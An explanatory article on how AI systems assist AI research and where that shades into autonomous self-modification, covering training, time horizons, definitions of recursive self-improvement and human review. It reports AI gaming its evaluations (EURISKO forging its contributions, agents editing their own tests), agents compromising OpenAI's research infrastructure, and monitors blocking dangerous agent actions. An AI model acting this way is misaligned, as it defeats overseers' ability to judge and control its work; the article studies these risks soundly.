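# AI systems that help build AI: assisted research and autonomous self-modification

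## How an AI model is built and where AI enters the work

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do work that goes into building AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies now have their own models write code, run experiments, produce training data and test newer models. Most of this is assisted research, in which AI does parts of the work while people choose the goals, judge the results and decide what to adopt. In autonomous self-modification, an AI system would change itself or its successor (a later model it helped build), and the change would take effect without a person choosing, judging or approving it. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about how a company makes a model.

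### From idea to release

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers inside it, called weights. Engineers write training code that adjusts the weights, rather than setting them by hand.

Suppose a company wants its next model to fix bugs in large programs more reliably. A researcher suspects that the model would improve if its training data held more records of how programmers changed their code over time. The researcher tests this on small models first, because a full-size training run, the process that produces a finished set of weights, can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. These experiments also use computing power, which the field calls compute. Some ideas turn out to be compute multipliers, methods that give the same capability for less training compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating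 AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and these multipliers. In this account, a company that triples its training compute and also finds methods that double the effect of that compute gets the effect of six times the compute.

Engineers next write the software that divides the training among the chips. They also collect text, remove duplicates and filter out poor material. Pretraining starts from random weights. The training code gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or a fragment of one) with the real token, and slightly adjusts the weights to make the real token more likely. After trillions of these corrections, the model can produce fluent text and working code, but it only continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions.

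Developers then train the model further, first on examples of good answers and then usually through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Each task sits in an environment, a small simulated workspace with the tools the task requires. For example, an environment might hold a faulty program and a set of hidden tests. The model tries many repairs, the tests show which ones work, and the training code adjusts the model's weights to make successful kinds of repair more likely. This method suits programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer. It is much harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports this limit, citing MIT Technology Review.

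Companies test models during training and again before release. Some tests measure ability. For example, SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, then checks whether the model's fix passes the project's tests. Other tests check for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, and their results can change the work under way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the developer of the Astra model confined it to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities.

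At release the company puts the model on its servers for customers to use. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual protections: training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and tracking tools after release. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which presents the findings of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that researchers inside the company often work with new models before the public can. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, such as conversation, and changing them takes more training.

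A released model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, an ordinary program around the model that gives it prompts, tools and memory. The scaffold passes the model a goal. The model then writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and these steps repeat until the work is finished or something stops it. A model that takes many steps by itself towards a goal in this way is called an agent. Agents now do most of AI's work on other AI.

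### Six phases of research work

Real development is less orderly than this sequence. Teams train several models at once, go back to earlier stages and abandon runs. The same kinds of work also recur across stages, such as writing experiment code for pretraining and again for RL. For that reason Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, sorts research tasks by activity rather than by stage of training. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) groups more than sixty tasks into six phases. The paper follows the example of O\*NET, a database that economists use to track automation across about 1,000 American occupations. O\*NET's own entry for computer research scientists is too coarse for this purpose, since it lists tasks as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software.

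| Phase | What it covers | A concrete task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Choose whether to scale up a new post-training recipe |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Plan an experiment that would test a hypothesis |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the code for that experiment |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watch a training run and restore it when it goes wrong |
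| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside research | Find out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write a memo on the main results |

AI is used in all six phases, but very unevenly, and most heavily in building. When OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into Epoch AI's categories, code for research and infrastructure was the dominant category in January 2026, and it had grown further by August. AI also helps prepare data. Toner and colleagues describe models that filter training text, and an employee of a leading company who used internal AI tools to generate RL environments in bulk. AI's help with building could greatly affect the pace of research, because building takes so much of the time. In an earlier Epoch AI study, researchers said hypotheses were quick to form but slow to implement.

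Agents have lately taken on much more of the running phase. OpenAI found notable growth in their use for monitoring runs and for technical help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when the company would normally expect it to take two or three days.

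In analysis, one model often grades another's output. Toner and colleagues found this practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge", at massive scale in data filtering, safety training and grading solutions. Researchers also work with agents to understand puzzling results, such as an unexpectedly low benchmark score. In communication, AI has begun to replace some conversations between colleagues. New data scientists at Anthropic have had Claude read the codebase and explain how its data pipelines fit together. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for researchers with stuck experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

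AI's role in design is more mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude can work out its own method for solving a loosely specified engineering problem, so people need to supply only the goal. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own research ideas, according to the UK AI Security Institute's introduction to the subject, *Technical primer*.

People still make most of the decisions. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. That measure probably understates the agents' part in planning, because a decision takes only a few lines, compared with thousands for a program. But it fits OpenAI's account, in which people choose the research priorities, pick which ideas and findings to pursue, and have the final say on enlarging, halting or releasing a system. Researchers call skill at making these choices "research taste".

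Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves the output. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are staff judgements, which the staff call quite subjective. They also note that the list follows the way people do research today, so it would miss progress that AI systems made in a very different way.

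### From code snippets to time horizons

According to Anthropic's account of its own work, the kind of help its staff get from AI has changed quickly. From 2023, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into their editors. In 2025, coding agents began to write and edit whole files, and Anthropic released an early version of its own agent, Claude Code, that February. By 2026, agents could run the code they wrote and delegate hours of work to other agents. OpenAI's researchers also use agents that launch subagents, and a growing number of these researchers run four or more agents at once.

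The best-known measure of this growth is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

METR finds the figure by timing people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and having the model attempt the same ones. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR's original method fits a curve to that decline. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the estimated chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For a higher chance of success, the task must be shorter. If *b* is 1, a model with an eight-hour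 horizon reaches 80% only on tasks of two hours or less.

METR (2026) put the doubling time of the longest horizons at 196 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. Growth has since sped up, and Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half. METR has since estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. In METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that abilities relevant to AI research are still growing fast and are becoming harder to measure.

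Single figures at this level are rough. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, made early in 2026, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives three reasons: the test had few very long tasks, METR had often guessed rather than measured how long those tasks took people, and the best models could already complete nearly all of the tasks. The November update added longer tasks.

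Even with new tasks, benchmarks still differ from real work. METR also asked models to design evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. This comparison is evidence against treating a time horizon as the length of assignment that a company can safely hand to a model. It does not refute the trend on METR's tasks, which are close to the build and run phases but very different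 from deciding what to research.

### Good's argument

The idea that machines might improve machines is much older than any of these systems. I. J. Good, a mathematician and early computer scientist who had worked with Alan Turing, gave it its classic form in 1964. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. In a passage that Toner and colleagues quote, Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

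Most of Good's argument follows from his definition, but the word "unquestionably" is doubtful. A machine that can design a better one may still have to wait for chips, electricity or the results of slow experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Good shows that a feedback loop could exist, but he doesn't establish how fast it would run.

For decades the argument had little practical bearing, because no machine could do a useful part of the design work. Now models do some of it every day, and the loop can begin before a machine outperforms people at everything. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could, on some definitions, start well before full automation, since AI would already be speeding up the researchers. The loop is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning that each improved system becomes better at producing the next improvement,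 though companies often use the term more loosely. Fortune (2026) reports that some people expect RSI to yield new ways of making AI systems follow human intentions, while many safety experts fear that such work would fall behind the growth in other abilities.

Some participants in the Georgetown workshop thought today's practice looked like the early stages of Good's loop. Others saw people using better tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets. The comparison fits much of the daily work, but AI models help build their successors, which spreadsheets barely do. The workshop also found that each new generation of models could take on tasks that had previously needed a person.

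## What separates assisted research from autonomous self-modification

Some of the Georgetown participants saw early self-improvement in the same work that others saw as better tools. Both groups could be partly right, because "autonomous self-modification" covers both how independently an AI system acts and whether it is changing itself or its successor. A system can score high on one and low on the other.

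An agent that spends a day alone repairing a bank's payment software works very independently, but it doesn't change itself. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), even highly capable robots also lack "improvement autonomy", the ability to get better without people driving the process. When such a robot fails in an unfamiliar way, it largely depends on a person to diagnose the problem or demonstrate a fix.

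A system can also modify itself with little human help while having no means of building a new language model. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a simulated robot that runs on a language model with frozen weights. The system may change only its harness (another word for scaffold), which here means the text that the model reads. With the texts it kept from five improvement runs, the robot passed 18 to 42 more of 99 unseen test episodes than it did with the starting text. The system could also rewrite the instructions that guided its revisions, but it kept only one such rewrite, and the benefit was unclear.

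Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word only to describe the structure of the process, in which the products of AI development feed back into AI development. The loop can run through many agents, both people and machines, and does not require one program that rewrites its own code. On this reading, a successor can count as "self" even though it has different weights and may come from a fresh training run.

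Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the two questions into a formula. They call the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the "improver", and write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k), Φ(k)]

where X is the thing that changes, I is the improver, Φ is the feedback it uses and k counts the rounds. X may be a single answer, the model's weights, the harness, the environment in which the model practises, or the improver itself. The feedback may come from people, from the results of actions or from other AI systems. Liu and colleagues treat the two dimensions as independent, so any kind of feedback can guide changes to any target. But in a company the "improver" is usually part person and part machine. An agent may propose a change and a person may apply it, and the formula does not show where one hands over to the other.

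### Six tests

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who describes an improvement process as autonomous must specify how much humans are involved and where. Six tests provide most of that information.

One distinction is what the AI changes, which might be a tool, such as a script that draws graphs, or the scaffold, the training data, the weights or the training method. An engineer can read an edit to a scaffold and quickly undo it, but the effects of new training data are spread across billions of weights that nobody can read directly. However, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that weights, memory and code do not correspond to fixed levels of self-improvement. For example, a note in a robot's memory could change how it learns from every later mistake, while a change to its weights might only steady its grip.

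One difference is who sets the goal. A person may set a broad goal and leave the AI to set narrower ones. For example, a manager may ask for cheaper training, and an agent may then decide by itself to look for a better way to mix the data. Knowing how much the person specified helps distinguish the two kinds of work. At Anthropic, engineers often supply a goal without a method, but Anthropic still finds large gaps between Claude and people in choosing which goals to pursue.

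Who proposed a change matters less than newspaper accounts suggest, because a researcher who checks an idea thoroughly can take it from an AI as safely as from a textbook. The danger is in the filtering that happens before the researcher sees the ideas. If an agent considers a thousand ideas and presents three, it has already made most of the choice. Diagnosis also filters ideas. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) places diagnosis before proposal, evaluation and adoption in the improvement cycle because it sets the objective that the proposals must meet.

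One difference between assisted research and autonomous self-modification is who judges a change and whether the AI can alter the test that decides if it counts as an improvement. An AI that can edit the test, its data or the recorded results can pass without improving anything. This problem is older than language models. Huxiu's Chinese-language introduction, *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), describes EURISKO, a 1981 program that learned to forge its contributions in a list of discoverers. The introduction recommends keeping the evaluator and the limits on permissions outside the control of the system being improved. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends separate version numbers for the agent, the updating procedure and the judge. These make it possible to check whether the judge changed between two measurements, which would make a higher score weak evidence of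 improvement.

Assisted research and autonomous self-modification differ partly in who approves the adoption of a change and whether that person understands it. Understanding a change means being able to explain what it does and name a way it might go wrong. Full approval means only that the change waits until a person agrees to it, so an organisation can have approval without understanding.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a change carries over into the system that makes the next change. A model that learns a customer's preferred date format retains a change, but that change doesn't affect later research. Even a change that carries over may not make the next improver better at improving, so *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a controlled comparison. The updated improver revises itself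 once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once with that knowledge frozen, on equal budgets. To count as recursion, the first version must do better on new failures than the second, and it must also outperform the improver that produced it.

The tests on goals, proposals, judging and approval measure how independently the AI works, while the tests on what changes and what carries over show whether it is working on itself.

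### One change under four arrangements

Each small correction to a weight *w* during training moves it in the direction that reduces the model's error:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) · g(t)

Here g(t) is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η(t) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and wastes compute if it is too low, so developers write a schedule that sets the rate for every step of the run. In a common schedule, the rate climbs briefly and then falls smoothly until the end. Suppose an AI suggests holding the rate steady for the first 80% of the run and lowering it to zero over the last 20%. The edit takes a few lines of code, and the company would use the new schedule to train the AI's successor.

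In the most cautious arrangement, a researcher reads the AI's suggestion, trains small models with each schedule, compares their errors on unseen text and decides which schedule to use. The AI has offered an idea, as a colleague might over lunch. This is assisted research, even though the change will affect every weight in the successor.

Alternatively, the agent runs the tests and a researcher approves the result, seeing only what the agent reports. Suppose the agent tries 40 schedules, none better than the old one, and each test has a 5% chance of showing an improvement that is only noise. The chance that at least one schedule passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A researcher who sees the winner and not the other 39 could easily approve a useless change. This is still assisted research, because the researcher judges the result and can refuse it, but the quality of that judgement depends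 on the agent's record of what it tried.

A company might then remove the wait for approval and have software add the new schedule to the training code whenever the error on a fixed set of texts falls by a fixed amount. People judged this rule when they chose the texts and the amount, but nobody judges the schedule itself. The AI can't change the test, but it can still pass with a schedule that makes the successor worse. This can happen if the test uses short runs, because lowering the learning rate early often improves the result of a short run but worsens that of a long one. This arrangement is already autonomous self-modification for the schedule, but it may not be for the successor as a whole if a person still decides whether to start the full run and whether to use the finished model.

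Finally, the AI could also choose how models are scored and train its successor. It might decide that "better" means a lower error on computer code, rewrite the test to match, start the training run and hand over to the new model, which then looks for the next change. A mistake in the scoring then carries over into the new model, which will choose or revise the next score. People still provide the chips and electricity and may have set a broad aim at the start, but they make no decisions after that.

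| Test | Person tests and adopts | AI tests, person approves | Fixed score decides | AI sets score and trains successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Training method | Training method | Training method | Training method, score and successor |
| Who set the goal | Person | Person | Person | AI, within a broad starting aim |
| Who proposed it | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Who judges it | Person | AI, on a test people set | Software, on a test the AI can't alter | AI, on a test it can alter |
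| Who approves it | Person who ran the tests | Person who reads the results | Nobody, for this change | Nobody |
| Carries over? | If the new model joins the research | If the new model joins the research | If the new model joins the research | Yes |

The AI proposes the schedule in every column, so readers can infer almost nothing about which arrangement produced an improvement from the fact that "AI designed" it. Public statements tend to omit the information needed to fill in the important rows. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, relays an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running the experiments as people direct. In this account people set the goal, but it is unclear who decides whether an experimental method is good enough for the next main model.

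### What the published definitions count

Companies disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others require full autonomy. Companies therefore describe similar practices differently. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, while Anthropic wrote of its own work, "We are not there yet."

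OpenAI uses two further terms for stages on the way. A "research intern" does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached this stage. By March 2028, it aims to have an "automated AI researcher" that would advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Both definitions describe an ability and include human supervision, but neither specifies what the supervisor must do. The same research intern could work under a person who approves each schedule or in a system that accepts schedules using a fixed score.

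OpenAI's "RSI Index" has a similar limit. Its tasks include debugging research systems and running machine-learning experiments, so it measures whether a model can take part in AI research. It does not measure whether the model's improvements make the next round of improvement more effective. Huxiu reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the index and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%.

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the ability of an AI system to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead defines a process, calling the growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation" and reserving "RSI" for the full automation of that process, with no need for human intervention.

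The most detailed scheme comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans* (September 2026), by Duan and colleagues, a group of 35 Chinese researchers that includes staff of ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has five levels, which The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises:

1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
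3. AI decides what the model learns next.
4. AI decides how the model adapts after release.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

Duan and colleagues placed 491 existing papers on this ladder. About 370, or 75.4%, fell at Levels 1 and 2, and 29, or 5.9%, reached Level 5. People may still set objectives, protect the evaluations, control access to resources and veto releases at Level 5, so it is less alarming than its position suggests. Level 5 also doesn't guarantee success, because sustaining gains over several generations of models remains an open problem.

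Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) judge self-improvement by its effects in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from the same month. Their criteria cover better task performance, retention of earlier capabilities, and better procedures for making further updates. They do not count repeated optimisation alone as self-improvement. They conclude that systems have kept useful changes and, in limited settings, improved how they produce later ones, but have not shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

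None of these sources discusses the learning-rate example, so the placements below are inferences from their definitions.

| Case | Anthropic | AISI | Duan and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed score adopts the AI's schedule | Not RSI | R&D automation | Level 2 | Not RSI without better later updates |
| AI redesigns the whole process, but a person must approve release | Probably RSI | Not RSI | Level 5 | RSI only with better later updates |
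| People approve everything, and each model finds improvements better than the last | Not RSI | R&D automation | Level 1 or 2 | Meets the main criterion |
| AI builds successors alone, but they are no better at research | RSI | RSI | Level 5, if it can redesign the process | Not RSI |

The definitions differ most on the last two cases. Improvement can become recursive while people approve every step, and an AI can build its successor alone without recursion. Anthropic's forecasts include a scenario in which efficiency gains compound while people still set directions and judge results. Anthropic considers this short of full RSI, but it could meet Wu and colleagues' criteria.

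Papers also use similar labels differently. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) calls it "self-evolution" when a fixed procedure keeps changing an agent, and RSI only when the procedure itself changes. The fixed-score case would therefore not count as RSI under that definition, but Duan and colleagues would give it a level of RSI. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) places its own improvement loop at the first three of Duan and colleagues' levels, although the model inside the loop never changes. Duan and colleagues use "Level 5" for a degree of control over the process, whereas *Who Improves the Robot?* requires for that level independent, controlled evidence that improvement becomes more effective over successive rounds.

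AISI's definition and the five levels concern control, so they are more useful for deciding who is in charge than the criteria of Wu and colleagues, which are better for predicting speed. The thresholds in companies' safety policies mix the two concerns.

### Whether there is a line at all

Many people see only a spectrum between assisted research and autonomous self-modification. A July 2026 survey, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describes Anthropic's history as a continuum from people writing all the code to agents training their successors. Elon Musk has similarly said of work on xAI's Grok models that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop". If autonomy grows in small steps, any dividing line between assistance and self-modification looks arbitrary.

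The share of work that AI does may well grow smoothly, but permissions often change all at once. A company either blocks the agent's account from writing to the files that hold the scoring test or it doesn't, and it either requires a person to approve new training code or lets software adopt it. It could automate 99% of its research by volume and keep both barriers, or automate 10% and remove them. However, if security fails, an agent can do things its permissions don't allow. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

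Gradual movement along a spectrum can still produce a sharp change in behaviour. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole AI research system, including the people, and finds that its stability depends on how strongly each improvement helps the next, how quickly further improvements get harder, and how long the feedback takes. A much simpler calculation illustrates the idea. If each unit of improvement leads to *g* further units, the total is 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which settles at 1/(1 − *g*) when *g* is below 1. The total is 2 when *g* is 0.5 and 10 when *g* is 0.9, but it grows without limit when *g* is 1 or more. This is a threshold for growth rather than for human control, since a company could cross it with people approving every change.

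In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Asking about configurations is sensible because a rule can apply to a particular permission, such as an agent's access to the test used to score it, without agreement on an overall autonomy score.

Another objection is that recursive self-improvement isn't new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. If using tools to build tools counts, engineers have been doing it for decades. For example, a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a machine, can translate the source code of its own next version.

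Thickstun is right under a broad definition, such as the one in *From AGI to ASI*, which covers AI that helps its own research and development, leading to better AI that helps more. But while the compiler deeply affects its successor, it has almost no independence, because it cannot choose a change to itself, test it or decide to keep it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the older, narrower theoretical use of the term to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who meant improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. A new compiler may not meet that definition, because it can produce faster programs without being any better at designing compilers.

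*The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* (Pickering, 2026) takes the opposite position, arguing that AI-assisted development is "fundamentally different" from self-improvement because people still define the training loop, select the objectives and check the data. This describes most current practice well. It is weaker as an argument that autonomous improvement will not follow, since people can hand over each of these tasks separately. In one safety project at Anthropic, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric while agents designed every experiment. The present division of labour does not show whether AI is able to do the remaining work well.

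### Approval in name only

The hardest objection is that a person who approves every change may still not control what the agents do. Suppose agents propose 60 changes to the training code each day and one engineer must approve them all. With eight hours and no other duties, the engineer has eight minutes for each. Some changes will need only that, but others would take a day to understand, and for those the engineer will have to trust the agent's summary.

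An engineer's approval is a form of control only if it depends on the quality of the change. If the engineer would have approved a harmful change just as readily, the review only adds a delay and a signature, and the outcome really depends on the test or on the agent that wrote the summary. A company could check for this by slipping changes with known faults into the queue and counting how many the engineer catches. The overall refusal rate would be a poor substitute, since an engineer who receives mostly good proposals should refuse few of them.

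Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. When Anthropic ran it on past changes, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This improves quality, but a Claude model reviewing Claude's code may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. The problem also extends beyond Anthropic. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing advanced systems, and that risks now emerge during development.

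A person can delegate checking and still control the research. The head of a chip project does not inspect every transistor, but relies on tests and on engineers who can be wrong in different ways, and can stop the work to look more closely at any part of it. The same standard is reasonable for AI research. The checks should be independent of the system they examine, and the person in charge should have the time and knowledge to reopen a decision.

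Meeting that standard may get harder as agents improve. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Someone who has to correct an agent partway through a task learns a good deal about what it is doing. At Anthropic, staff corrected Claude or took over from it steadily less often over the course of a year. This is a welcome sign of skill, but it also removes one way people come to understand a change before they approve it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

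When reviewers don't have time to judge the changes, a process that requires human approval works in practice like one in which a fixed score decides. A company can end up in this situation without editing its written procedure, by sending each reviewer more changes. If the agent also controls the test, the score is no longer fixed.

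## How much of the daily engineering and research AI agents do

An engineer's ability to judge a change depends on how many changes arrive and how much agents have done before the engineer sees them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published figures on their agents' work, but each measured at a different point in the process. Following one change from start to finish helps show what each company counted.

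### From request to merge

Suppose a training run crashes and restarts, and a researcher notices that the run is repeating text the model has already seen. The repetition wastes compute and could spoil a comparison with another run. The researcher describes the problem to a coding agent, names the affected run and asks for a fix that doesn't slow data loading.

The agent first searches the codebase, the company's shared collection of program files, for the code that saves a run's position in the data, and checks the logs from the crash. Suppose it finds that eight programs read the data in parallel but the code saves only one position for all of them. It then writes a plan to save a separate position for each program. Some researchers ask to see the plan before the agent edits anything, because a mistaken plan takes a minute to correct at this stage and perhaps a day later.

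The agent edits the code on a branch, a separate copy where its mistakes can't affect anyone else's work. It also writes a test that simulates a crash and checks that no passage appears twice. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. The agent then runs the existing tests to check whether the repair broke anything else, and edits again if any fail. It can repeat this cycle many times unsupervised. But an agent that writes both the repair and its test can make the same mistake in both. If it wrongly assumes that there are always eight readers, its test will also use eight, and the fault will return on the first run that uses sixteen.

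Once the tests pass, the agent submits the change for review, with the old and new lines side by side and a short explanation. At Anthropic, the automated Claude reviewer then looks for bugs and security flaws. An engineer who knows that part of the code reads the change and either approves it or asks for corrections. Merging puts the change into the main version of the code, which later training runs will use. Engineers can reverse a merge in minutes, but if a training run has used faulty code for a week, they may have to return to an earlier copy of the weights and lose that week's training.

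In Anthropic's case of the training jobs that crashed after a routine upgrade, Claude had to look for the cause on the live cluster. It tested one setting at a time, which is slow but sound, because changing five at once could have stopped the crashes without showing which one was responsible. The cause was a debugging flag, a switch that usually makes a program report extra detail about its own operation. Nearly all the difficulty was in finding it, and a repair of this kind may change only one line.

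Review protects the codebase, but much of the risk in such a case comes before any merge. An agent with access to a live cluster can do harm while it is still investigating, for example by stopping a colleague's job. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on measurements that Anthropic published in September, describes a monitor that checks agents' actions before they run and can block or alter dangerous ones. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. The rate alone doesn't show whether agents rarely try anything dangerous or the monitor misses much of what they try.

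### Shares of the code

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic measures the share by tracing merged lines back to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files generated by other programs, not written by people. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate also covers scripts and experimental code.

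In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's article also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but the two baselines can't give exactly the same multiple, because output had already begun to rise in 2025.

The share and the growth together give a rough check on the tracing. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all typed by hand, would merge 800 after eightfold growth. If Claude wrote 80% of those, 160 would remain. Engineers who spend the day directing agents are unlikely to type more than they did in 2024, so a good part of those 160 lines is probably Claude's untraced work or automatically generated code. If Claude wrote 90%, 80 would remain, which is more plausible.

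These figures don't measure the value of the code. An agent may use 200 lines where a careful programmer would need 40, and the longer version raises both the share and the total. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Line counts can also understate the value of work, since a fix like the one to the debugging flag adds very little to the count.

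They also mix work that people would have done anyway with work that nobody would have started. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Few companies would assign someone to that job for four years, so the fixes improved the product but didn't save four years of anyone's time.

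Another way to estimate the value of agents' work is to compare their tasks with the prices in freelance job postings. Anthropic did this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that the estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25% over those seven months. The study covers users in general, few of whom build AI models, and freelance postings are a poor guide to the value of work such as fixing a training cluster. Still, a similar estimate for Anthropic's own staff would be more informative than a count of lines of code.

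Google puts the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%. That figure covers the whole company, including many engineers who work on search, advertising, maps and phones, so it describes Google's software work in general better than the development of Gemini, its family of models. It also doesn't measure how much work programmers delegate, because "AI code" includes both accepted suggestions for finishing a half-typed line and code from agents given a whole task.

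The share of code written by AI is most misleading when people read it as a measure of speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers an August risk report in which Anthropic credited Claude with a "large majority" of merged code but did not yet believe that the company's research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a low-confidence guess that Anthropic's staff were sped up by about 1.55 times, compared with the fourfold gain the staff estimated in a survey.

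AI can write a large share of an engineer's code and still make the engineer only modestly faster. If an engineer spent 30% of the week typing code and AI took over all of it instantly, the rest of the work would still take 70% of a week, so the engineer would be about 1.4 times as fast.

### Hours, dollars and tokens

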